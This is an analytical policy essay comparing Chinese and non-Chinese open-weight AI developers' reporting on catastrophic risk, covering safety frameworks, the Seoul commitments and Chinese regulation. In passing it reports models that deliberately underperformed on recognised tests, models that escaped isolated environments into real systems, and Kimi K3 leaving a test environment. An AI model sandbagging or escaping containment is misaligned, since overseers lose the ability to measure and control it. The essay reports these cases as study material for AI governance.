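# Mistral and other non-Chinese open developers as a baseline for Chinese catastrophic-risk reporting

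## What is being compared, and why a comparison group is needed

Open-weight AI models have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Developers in many countries release them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that by late 2025 Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with those from the rest of the world or moved ahead. The best-known Chinese models come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

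The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in *Two Loops* (2026) that China's leading labs had, with some exceptions, openly published details of their models. The labs publish far less about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks on a large scale or escape human control. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety-test results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of the 31 had a result published by launch day. For 813 releases, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure.

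Readers often take this silence as specific to China. In September 2025, the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes cited experts who attributed it to Beijing's caution about AI risks, which they said leads companies to keep quiet to avoid shaking market confidence. Policy proposals also target developers by nationality. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026), for example, wants the US Department of Commerce to publish a national-security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. As a remedy for missing risk reports, that makes more sense if the silence is specific to Chinese developers than if most open developers share it. SemiAnalysis's 857 models all come from Chinese companies, so the 3.6% rate does not show how those companies compare with developers elsewhere.

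### Open weights, technical reports and system cards

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) separates them from the training data and the code. "Open source" in the older sense would mean sharing all three, but most "open" AI releases leave some out. A company can therefore release a model while keeping much of how it was made private.

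The weights matter most for risk. Whoever holds them can train the model further and remove its safeguards at little cost, and the developer can't recall the copies. Licence terms are a weak substitute for that control. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence forbade. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, notes in passing in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that anyone with enough computing power can use such a model however they like, including for cyberattacks.

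A developer can publish two kinds of document with a model. A technical report describes how the developer built the model and how well it performs. A system card reports safety tests and the decisions the developer based on them. Titles vary, so readers can distinguish the two by whether the results are used to show performance or to assess safety.

Developers can report the same benchmark as a measure of performance or as evidence about risk. CyberGym measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Z.ai's technical report for its GLM-5 model gives a CyberGym score of 43.2% as a measure of performance. Future of Life Institute staff, who reviewed the report for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, noted that the score was not connected to risk assessment. Anthropic also ran CyberGym, on Claude Opus 4.7, but its system card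 presents the result as evidence about cyber risk, alongside a UK government institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, and states what Anthropic concluded about the danger. The same card spends about ten pages on biological and chemical weapons and concludes that the model needs strong protections against misuse but does not cross Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

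### Three things that go by the name of safety

Even a section headed "safety" may contain no catastrophic-risk reporting, because three different kinds of test share the word. Suppose a user asks a model what would make a flu strain spread more easily between people. (The three results below are invented.)

*Content safety* means preventing outputs that are illegal, offensive or politically prohibited. Suppose a model answers a question with a dry summary of research on disease transmission. The summary contains no insults and doesn't discuss the origins of a recent epidemic, a subject the local authorities restrict. A reviewer checking the answer against a list of prohibited content would pass it.

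A *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If testers give a model 200 such requests and it declines 180, including the flu question, its refusal rate is 90%.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests what a model could do for an attacker, or on its own, rather than what it agrees to do. Here the testers take a version trained not to refuse and ask it the flu question, followed by several dozen more about experiments that went wrong. Virologists grade the answers, which are better than those of eight in ten biologists with doctorates. This result holds even though the released version declines to answer.

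Real evaluations are much like the third case. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 52 laboratory protocols, with three troubleshooting questions on each, and compared it with twelve PhD scientists. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Anthropic tested variants of Opus 4.7 after removing their refusal training.

A model's refusal rate can be a poor guide to its capability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Because a high refusal rate can hide a capability from evaluators, developers measure capability on versions that don't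 refuse.

Refusals matter even less when a model's weights are open. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of its American reference models. It added that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. A refusal rate describes the model as released, but an attacker with the weights can modify it.

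The Future of Life Institute's grades follow the same division. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms, which is based largely on safety benchmarks that measure things like appropriate refusals. Both got an F for risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations. SemiAnalysis counts 31 "safety-evaluation" results, a label that could cover all three kinds of test, so 3.6% is probably an upper limit on how often these companies report a dangerous capability.

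### Safety frameworks and the promises made in Seoul

A system card usually applies a policy that the developer has already published, such as a frontier safety framework. The framework sets out which severe risks the developer tests for, what results trigger action and what that action is. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025.

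The core of such a policy is a chain of if-then commitments. The developer describes how a model could cause a catastrophe, then names the capability that would make it possible. Anthropic's policy at the time, for instance, set a threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The developer commits to testing for that capability at set times, using methods that do not underestimate the model. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply stronger protections, and if those are not ready, it must stop release or even development. METR found nine recurring elements in all, and the rest concern the security of the model weights, accountability and revision of the policy.

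The twelve frameworks vary in completeness, and only nine set capability thresholds. The one from Cohere, a Canadian developer, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but sets no thresholds. One of the nine framework elements, protecting weights from theft, serves no purpose once a developer has published the weights. An open developer's framework therefore has to rely mainly on the decision whether to release a model.

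Many of these frameworks go back to a promise. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed at first and four more joined later. The original list, which the policy archive AGORA (2024) reproduces with the full text, includes Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai, neither of which had published a framework by July 2026. The signatories undertook to:

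- publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025;
- assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- withhold a model altogether, in the extreme, if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds;
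- be publicly transparent about how they carry all this out.

The transparency promise exempts information if sharing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the public benefit. The text also applies only to "frontier" models, which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company a few months behind the leaders could therefore argue that the text doesn't cover its current model. It would be harder for a company to argue that it is exempt from the promise to publish a framework by a fixed date.

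### What a baseline does

A baseline is a comparison group that shows how often something happens when the suspected cause is absent. If six in ten patients on a new drug had headaches, a doctor needs to know how many similar people had headaches without it before she can blame the drug. Here the outcome is that a developer gives no account of catastrophic risk, and the suspected cause is that the developer is Chinese.

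Suppose nine of ten Chinese open-weight developers publish nothing about catastrophic risk. If nine of ten comparable developers elsewhere also publish nothing, then knowing that a company is Chinese does not help predict whether it will publish anything on the subject, and "because it is Chinese" becomes a much weaker explanation for its silence. If only three of ten elsewhere publish nothing, a large difference remains to be explained.

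If non-Chinese open developers such as Mistral report as little about catastrophic risk as Chinese developers do, the case for a specifically Chinese cause is weaker, because no such cause is needed to explain the silence. It isn't ruled out, though, since two companies can keep quiet for different reasons. One may do so because its government discourages publicity, and the other because its managers think the risks are exaggerated.

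Chinese firms' risk reporting is usually compared with that of companies that differ from them in several ways. In Digitimes, Sarah Sun, who heads a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, contrasted the discretion of Chinese firms with the regular risk reports of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies are American, keep their best models closed, lead in capability and have safety frameworks. Any of these traits could account for the difference in reporting, so a fair comparison has to separate their effects.

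A developer's nationality determines which government it answers to, but does not alone determine whether it reports on catastrophic risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, publishes the kind of evaluation that Chinese company reports lack, most recently in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In the July 2025 edition, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested fell into its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk. An institute that assesses many models has less to lose than a company describing its own product, so these evaluations show that such publication is possible in China, but not much more.

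Releasing open weights could lead a developer to report more or less. The release can't be undone, which seems to call for more evidence beforehand. But the developer may see less need to report because outsiders with the weights can run the tests themselves, as SaferAI and CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

*Capability* matters because the developer of a weak model has little to report. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Z.ai handled risk differently as its models improved, though its nationality and openness stayed the same. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym and came with no risk assessment. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August 2026, the best result to that date, and Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from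 the education company DeepLearning.AI. This is one company over half a year, during a heated public debate about open weights, so capability may not fully explain the change.

The trait that changed most recently is *having a framework*. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no framework, while the other five companies in its index had one. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes restrictions on opening the weights. A model that DeepSeek clears for its hosted service will need separate approval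 before anyone can download it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The same article reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones, which is close to a test of marginal risk.

The traits are also hard to separate in the July list. All four companies without a framework release open weights, and three of them are Chinese. That leaves Mistral as the only non-Chinese open developer without a framework, and one company is a weak baseline.

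### Not testing and not publishing

When a developer publishes no result for a test, it may never have run the test, or it may have run it and kept the result private. Outsiders see only what the developer publishes, so they can't tell which. SemiAnalysis allowed that the companies behind the 813 releases without a disclosure could have tested in private.

DeepSeek may have tested for frontier risks without publishing the results. Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of these risks. Nobody outside learned its scope or date. Under the Seoul commitments, signatories should share details they cannot make public with their home governments, among others. A company could therefore test thoroughly and brief officials without mentioning the tests in its technical report.

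The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reliance on public information makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice. An F for risk assessment in its index is therefore firm evidence about what a company published, but weaker evidence about what it did internally. The institute sent a 35-question survey to all nine companies in the index in April 2026, but this has not resolved the problem. Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

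The two explanations apply at different stages, testing and publication. According to The Next Web, Webster says China's rules aim at political content and social stability more than at catastrophic misuse, which would explain why a company never ran the tests. The experts in Digitimes describe pressure to be discreet, which would explain why a company ran the tests but kept the results private. Either way, the technical report would contain no test results, so counting such reports can't show which explanation is correct.

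## The case that sparse catastrophic-risk reporting is distinctively Chinese

Two explanations attribute the silence to China itself. The regulatory explanation, from researchers who study Chinese AI law, is that officials require developers to test for political and social harms but only advise them about catastrophic ones. The national-security explanation, which comes partly from the experts in Digitimes, is that a company that admitted to a dangerous capability could displease the Chinese government or give foreign governments grounds to restrict the company.

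### What a developer must do before release

The main Chinese rule on chatbots and similar products is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* of August 2023. It comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the procedure. Before opening a service to the public, a developer has to:

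1. check whether the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, because Article 17 imposes registration and a security assessment on services that could;
2. assemble documents showing that the training data complied with the rules, that the people who labelled the data followed the required procedure, and that the company has a sound plan for monitoring the service after launch;
3. test the model against 31 risks, which range over content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability;
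4. register the model with the regulator and pass the assessment.

The document requirements and the 31 risks come from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from April 2025. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, and it carries no penalties of its own. Companies still follow it because, according to the Future of Life Institute, regulators use it to judge whether they have met the binding measures. A company that fails the standard is therefore likely to fail the measures too. Penalties under China's national rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores and loss of a licence.

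The assessment mostly concerns what the model tells its users. Under Article 4 of the measures, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", treats people fairly and is reasonably transparent and reliable. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, described a draft of the standard as primarily a way to stop models producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* gives examples ranging from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. An earlier standard, which CSET also translated, included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history.

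These tests cover content safety, with some checks on refusals, but not dangerous capabilities. It is also unclear how strictly officials apply them. In its note on the final text, CSET questioned how enforceable the tougher provisions were, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release models.

The results go to the regulator. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither the measures nor the standard requires the company to publish anything. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese standards also allow a developer to commission an outside assessment but do not require one. A developer could therefore document its safety testing in detail, for officials only, without covering biological weapons.

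The rules also leave a gap for open-weight developers, because they apply to services. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard*, quoted a draft of GB/T 45654-2025 that covered anyone who provides generative AI through interactive or programmable interfaces, which in practice means a chatbot or a connection for other companies' software. Uploading weights for others to download seems to be neither. Zhang and colleagues also cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that lists exemptions for open source among the main features of Chinese AI regulation. If officials read the rules that way, a developer faces much less scrutiny over the weights it releases than over its own chatbot, even though the chatbot can be switched off and the weights can't be recalled.

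### What the assessment leaves out

In its July 2026 review, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or recommended national standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, meaning the severe risks of the most capable models.

TC260, the Chinese national committee for cybersecurity standards that wrote the 31-risk standard, had already considered these risks. In an earlier version, released in February 2024, it told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Today's compulsory testing doesn't cover any such catastrophic misuse. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators register a model only if its developer has a frontier safety framework and has run dangerous-capability evaluations. The existing procedure would need few changes, since it already has a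 documents stage and a testing stage.

For now, catastrophic risk appears in advisory documents. The most important is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre issued in September 2025. It covers the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In the passage quoted by China Daily, developers train models on broad datasets that may contain the basic science of such weapons, and some models can also look up further material, so terrorists could use a model to learn how to design and make a weapon. Other clauses call for regular tests of whether a model could escape human control. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the new material on weapons a significant change, but noted that the framework is not binding and that the Party also has an "unwavering focus" on information content.

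A draft standard from Shanghai comes closer to requiring a dangerous-capability evaluation. Article 5.8 lists abilities that a developer should watch for in a large model, including writing malicious software, enabling biological or chemical weapons, deceiving people, and replicating or improving itself. Article 6.1.8, which sets out what the developer must evaluate, covers only cyberattacks: malicious code, phishing emails, password cracking, exploiting vulnerabilities, and manipulating people into giving up access. Article 7 calls for a detailed report with quantitative results, an analysis of false positives and false negatives, and suggestions for improvement. A Chinese developer that followed the draft would produce something like the cyber chapter of an American system card, but nothing on biology. However, the standard would be recommended and local to Shanghai, while Z.ai builds its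 models in Beijing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba build theirs in Zhejiang province. The Future of Life Institute considers the standard's final scope and its chances of national adoption uncertain.

A Chinese developer with a few weeks before a launch therefore has more incentive to test its chatbot's answers about the Party's history than to test whether the chatbot would help with a pathogen. A wrong answer about the Party could cost the developer its place in the app stores, while no national rule penalises it for never running the pathogen test.

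### Newer rules, up to December 2026

Chinese authorities have issued a good deal on AI since Framework 2.0. In October 2025 the legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but the clause created no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newest binding rule covers AI companions. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, it dates from April 2026, with effect from 15 July, and tightens protection for children.

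In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. That is closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the 31-risk list, but these provisions cover how a developer runs a system, not what it tells the public.

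Officials also began work on a national safety benchmark for large models. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) wrote that it targets problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are confident false statements. According to BIIA's more detailed repost of the article, the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. That number matches the existing list of risks, which suggests that officials are refining the list rather than adding catastrophic risks to it.

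*Framework 3.0* followed on 14 September. TC260 drew it up with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that recognised a test and deliberately underperformed, and others that escaped an isolated environment and broke into real systems outside it. It also covers the removable safeguards of open models. On catastrophic risk, however, TC260 says it plans to study what norms people could agree on. The preface states that the aim is to build consensus, and TC260 has no enforcement powers.

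In practice, Chinese regulators still prioritize content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) found in October that enforcement had intensified during the year, and attributed this to the labelling of AI-generated content and to sector-specific rules.

In early November China's economic planning agency announced plans for laws and standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies likely to fall under them. Officials released no text or timetable, so the gap that the Future of Life Institute described in July remained in early December.

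### Deference to the state

The lack of a legal requirement can't by itself explain why a company doesn't report on catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, two years before California's law requiring such frameworks. The regulatory explanation also assumes that Chinese companies take their lead from the state, while American companies make voluntary commitments.

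There is decent evidence for the premise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese companies widely adopt standards that are formally optional, and even a draft can prompt them to adjust early to keep regulators' goodwill. Official approval also affects who gets subsidies and government contracts.

Chinese companies have made safety pledges too, but through bodies close to the government. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that these closely resemble the Seoul commitments and even share identical phrases. The organisers were a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and an industry alliance that the ministry guides. Singer adds that the alliance's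 earlier recommendations became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Such pledges may therefore be early versions of regulation more than voluntary promises.

The Chinese pledge also lacks the risk thresholds that are central to the Seoul text. Singer suggests that the government wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that thresholds would have seemed too restrictive. A revised version in July 2025 asked signatories to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which is vague. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results.

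Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized this deference, writing that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The best reply is in the institute's own background note on Chinese regulation: Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because they answer to regulators through other channels. A Chinese regulator can shut a service down, but nobody could stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta when they weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Someone who cares about accountability in general might reasonably prefer the Chinese arrangement.

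The reply has some merit as a defence of the companies, but it also supports the view that their sparse reporting is Chinese in origin, because a company that answers to officials has less reason to write for the public. Those officials ask mostly about content. The reply would be much stronger if the CAC privately received test results on biological weapons, but companies don't have to include any in the required assessment.

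DeepSeek's policy of 3 December does not fully fit either side's account. The company published it less than three months after Framework 3.0 and about a month after new laws were announced, as one would expect if it follows official signals. But no binding rule required DeepSeek to publish the policy, so it did more than it would have done out of deference alone.

### The fear of admitting a danger

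The national-security explanation concerns a developer deciding whether to publish a worrying result. In China, publishing it could make the product harder to get approved and funded. Chang and Hsiao report in the Digitimes article *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that risky models struggle to win acceptance from Chinese regulators and investors. American companies, by contrast, publish risk assessments partly to raise money. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", so a company that reported the opposite about its own model would publicly contradict him.

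A Chinese developer that admits to a catastrophic risk could have the admission used against it abroad. If its technical report stated that a model gives real help in making a pathogen, an American official who already wanted to ban the company's products could cite the report. Chinese developers have grounds for expecting hostility. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). China called American accusations of AI theft "groundless", according to a headline in The Straits Times. Some of the same companies face US allegations of military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

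The pressure is real, but its link to risk reporting is an inference. The accusations were about copying, and a company could face them whether or not its model was dangerous. The published accounts do not identify a developer that withheld a result because it feared foreign restrictions or its own government. DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation of frontier risks comes closest, but the unnamed sources who described it gave no reason for keeping it private. Outside experts supplied the reason when explaining how Chinese companies behave in general.

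Two further facts weaken the explanation. Once a model's weights are public, foreign governments can test it themselves, so a developer's silence hides little. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the news came out anyway. American companies also have reason to fear restrictions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national-security grounds. The difference may be that a Chinese company has two governments to worry about, one of them hostile.

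### What the view predicts

An open-weight developer outside China does not have to pass checks for 31 listed content risks or wait for the CAC to signal which dangers matter, and it has less reason to expect the US government to use its admissions against it. One would therefore expect non-Chinese developers of similar size and openness to report noticeably more about catastrophic risk, even after accounting for European and American disclosure laws.

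If sparse catastrophic-risk reporting is distinctively Chinese, comparable open developers elsewhere should report more on dangerous-capability evaluations and how the results affected their decision to release the weights. Better refusal rates or longer sections on offensive content would not show this difference. One non-Chinese company that doesn't report on catastrophic risks would be compatible with the view, since any company can be careless, but widespread omission among comparable open developers outside China would count heavily against it.

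## The case that it is typical of open developers without a safety framework

The rival view is that companies in any country report on catastrophic risk once they have built internal procedures for assessing it. Most Chinese open-weight developers have not built these procedures, and neither have some open-weight developers elsewhere. If this view is right, Chinese regulation and US suspicion do little to explain Chinese developers' reporting on catastrophic risk.

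### How a framework leads to a published result

Amazon is a useful example because it has a framework and now also releases open weights, most recently those of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Its procedure, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets it out, runs roughly as follows:

1. Amazon names three dangers (CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and automated AI research) and describes the capabilities that would pose a severe risk to the public.
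2. Before deployment, a team tests each frontier model for those capabilities, trying to get the most out of it.
3. If a model crosses a threshold, the team reports this to the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.
4. Senior leaders review the plan for reducing the risk and the tests of the safeguards, then decide whether to launch.
5. Amazon publishes information about the evaluation when it launches the model.

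Most of the work of reporting is finished before the fifth step, because the company needs it for a decision it has to make anyway. Someone has already designed the tests, run them and written up the results clearly enough for executives to act on. To publish, the company mainly has to decide what to leave out.

At a company without a safety framework, the engineers who built the model write the technical report, and they describe its architecture, training and benchmark scores because that is the material they have. To add a section on biological weapons, one of them would have to find biologists, agree with them on what result would be alarming, and persuade a manager to wait for the results. The section can be missing simply because nobody was responsible for producing it, even if nobody concealed anything.

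Publishing the framework adds some pressure to follow it, because outsiders and staff can then point to a skipped test as a broken promise. Anthropic's policy names an officer responsible for carrying it out and lets employees report breaches anonymously.

None of this depends on nationality. The companies with frameworks in December 2025 included G42 of the United Arab Emirates, where a board of named executives oversees testing, and Naver of South Korea. METR's *Published company policies* also offers an example framework for developers not yet at the frontier, so a small company doesn't have to start from scratch.

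The last step is the weakest. Meta had a framework in 2025, but Özcan and colleagues point out that it did not commit the company to publishing anything. Meta then released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against the framework. The view is therefore more plausible if it is limited to frameworks that require publication. Frameworks may also explain less than they seem to, because managers' worry about catastrophic risk may lead them both to write a framework and to publish results.

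### Why a company might not build one

Safety testing takes people and money. Stanford HAI describes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as working under tight limits on computing power and other resources, which lead each of them to concentrate on a single flagship model. Hiring a biologist to write test questions about pathogens would use some of those resources without improving that model.

The cost of testing depends on the kind of test, but running one can be very cheap. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. One long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so ten runs per model come to less than $500. The specialists who build such a network cost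 more, although a developer could ask a government institute to run the test.

Biology tests are harder to run cheaply than hacking tests. Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials of how much the model helped novices, which require volunteers and expert graders. A tight budget is therefore a better excuse for a missing biology trial than for a missing hacking score. Alibaba, a large company with its own cloud business, doesn't have that excuse, yet the Future of Life Institute gave it the same F for risk assessment as the much smaller Z.ai.

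Customers don't seem to ask for these tests. Stanford HAI suggests that people choose open models for their running costs, fit with existing infrastructure and performance on particular jobs. Open models do well on price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. A company choosing a model for its help desk gains little from knowing whether the model can troubleshoot a virus culture, and if someone does misuse the model, the victims will mostly be people outside the company.

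The business model adds to the problem. Open-weight developers give away a model and hope that its users will buy other services, so a warning that puts off cautious corporate users, or a delay that lets a rival release first, would reduce those sales.

There is also little sign that investors reward candour. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned about the model's hacking ability, and its shares fell by nearly 4% that day, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The fall may have had nothing to do with the warning. An analyst quoted in the same article was worried instead that the company's finances were "completely unsustainable".

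### Danger as advertising

Some Chinese commentators think AI companies benefit greatly from announcing dangers. Shortly before the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Chinese technology outlet LeiTech argued that American safety reports have become a form of marketing, with frightening results used to prove that a model is powerful. It compared them to the smartphone benchmark AnTuTu. Some phone makers set their devices to run at full speed whenever they detected the test, so scores rose faster than everyday performance. In LeiTech's view, AI companies likewise compete over dramatic dangers while neglecting ordinary ones, such as scammers who clone a grandchild's voice.

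LeiTech's main evidence is that the reports come out alongside new products. But a framework that requires tests before release would produce the same timing, so the timing doesn't show whether the reports are marketing or routine procedure.

If the marketing theory is right, though, it is odd that open developers pass up the publicity. Perhaps the advertisement works only for a company selling the most capable model. A company that competes by selling a cheap, good-enough model gains less from calling it dangerous, and few people would believe it if the model were far behind. If so, such a company would probably start to talk about danger as its models approached the frontier.

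Z.ai attributed the two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen noted in Reuters that Z.ai's plan to widen access in stages echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before. Z.ai's warning about the model may have been both sincere and good advertising.

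The episode also counts against the strictest form of the framework view. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found that Z.ai had no safety framework, so a company can apparently delay a release for safety reasons without one.

### The defence of being behind

A developer with a weaker model has a more respectable reason for saying little, because its release adds little risk. If a company releases a model that scores 40 on a test of hacking skill when anyone can already download one that scores 60, an attacker will use the stronger one. The company could reasonably argue that a long report on its own model's dangers would waste effort.

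This argument needs a measurement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a rule that G42 has based on it. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model already shown to be clearly below the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. The rule requires a score for the new model and a properly tested model to compare it with. A developer that relies on this argument could fit both in one paragraph of a technical report, so it has little excuse for leaving them out.

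It is better to compare an open model with the strongest model people can already download than with the best closed models, which developers often use. An attacker can't simply switch to a closed model, because its owner can monitor users, block requests and close accounts. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Z.ai could therefore have truthfully said it was behind the frontier while releasing what was probably the best hacking model attackers could download.

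In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models on 3 December using an index of general capability. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI had put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026, up from about three months in its estimate of October 2025.

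The gap looks wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap widened after July.

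Results also vary by type of benchmark. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed the frontier by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private test questions and by four to six months on those with public ones. A developer that quotes only public benchmarks may therefore make its model look closer to the frontier than it is. That helps sales but weakens any claim that the release adds little risk.

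The argument gets weaker with time even if the gap stays the same, because closed models keep improving. A model four months behind today can do far more damage than one that was four months behind a year ago. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of six or seven months, open models would reach that level in October or November, though AISI warns that its results do not predict whether they will match those jumps.

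Open models are already strong enough to do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from late October in which GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A closed model could do the same thing better, but that doesn't protect people who are still waiting for the update.

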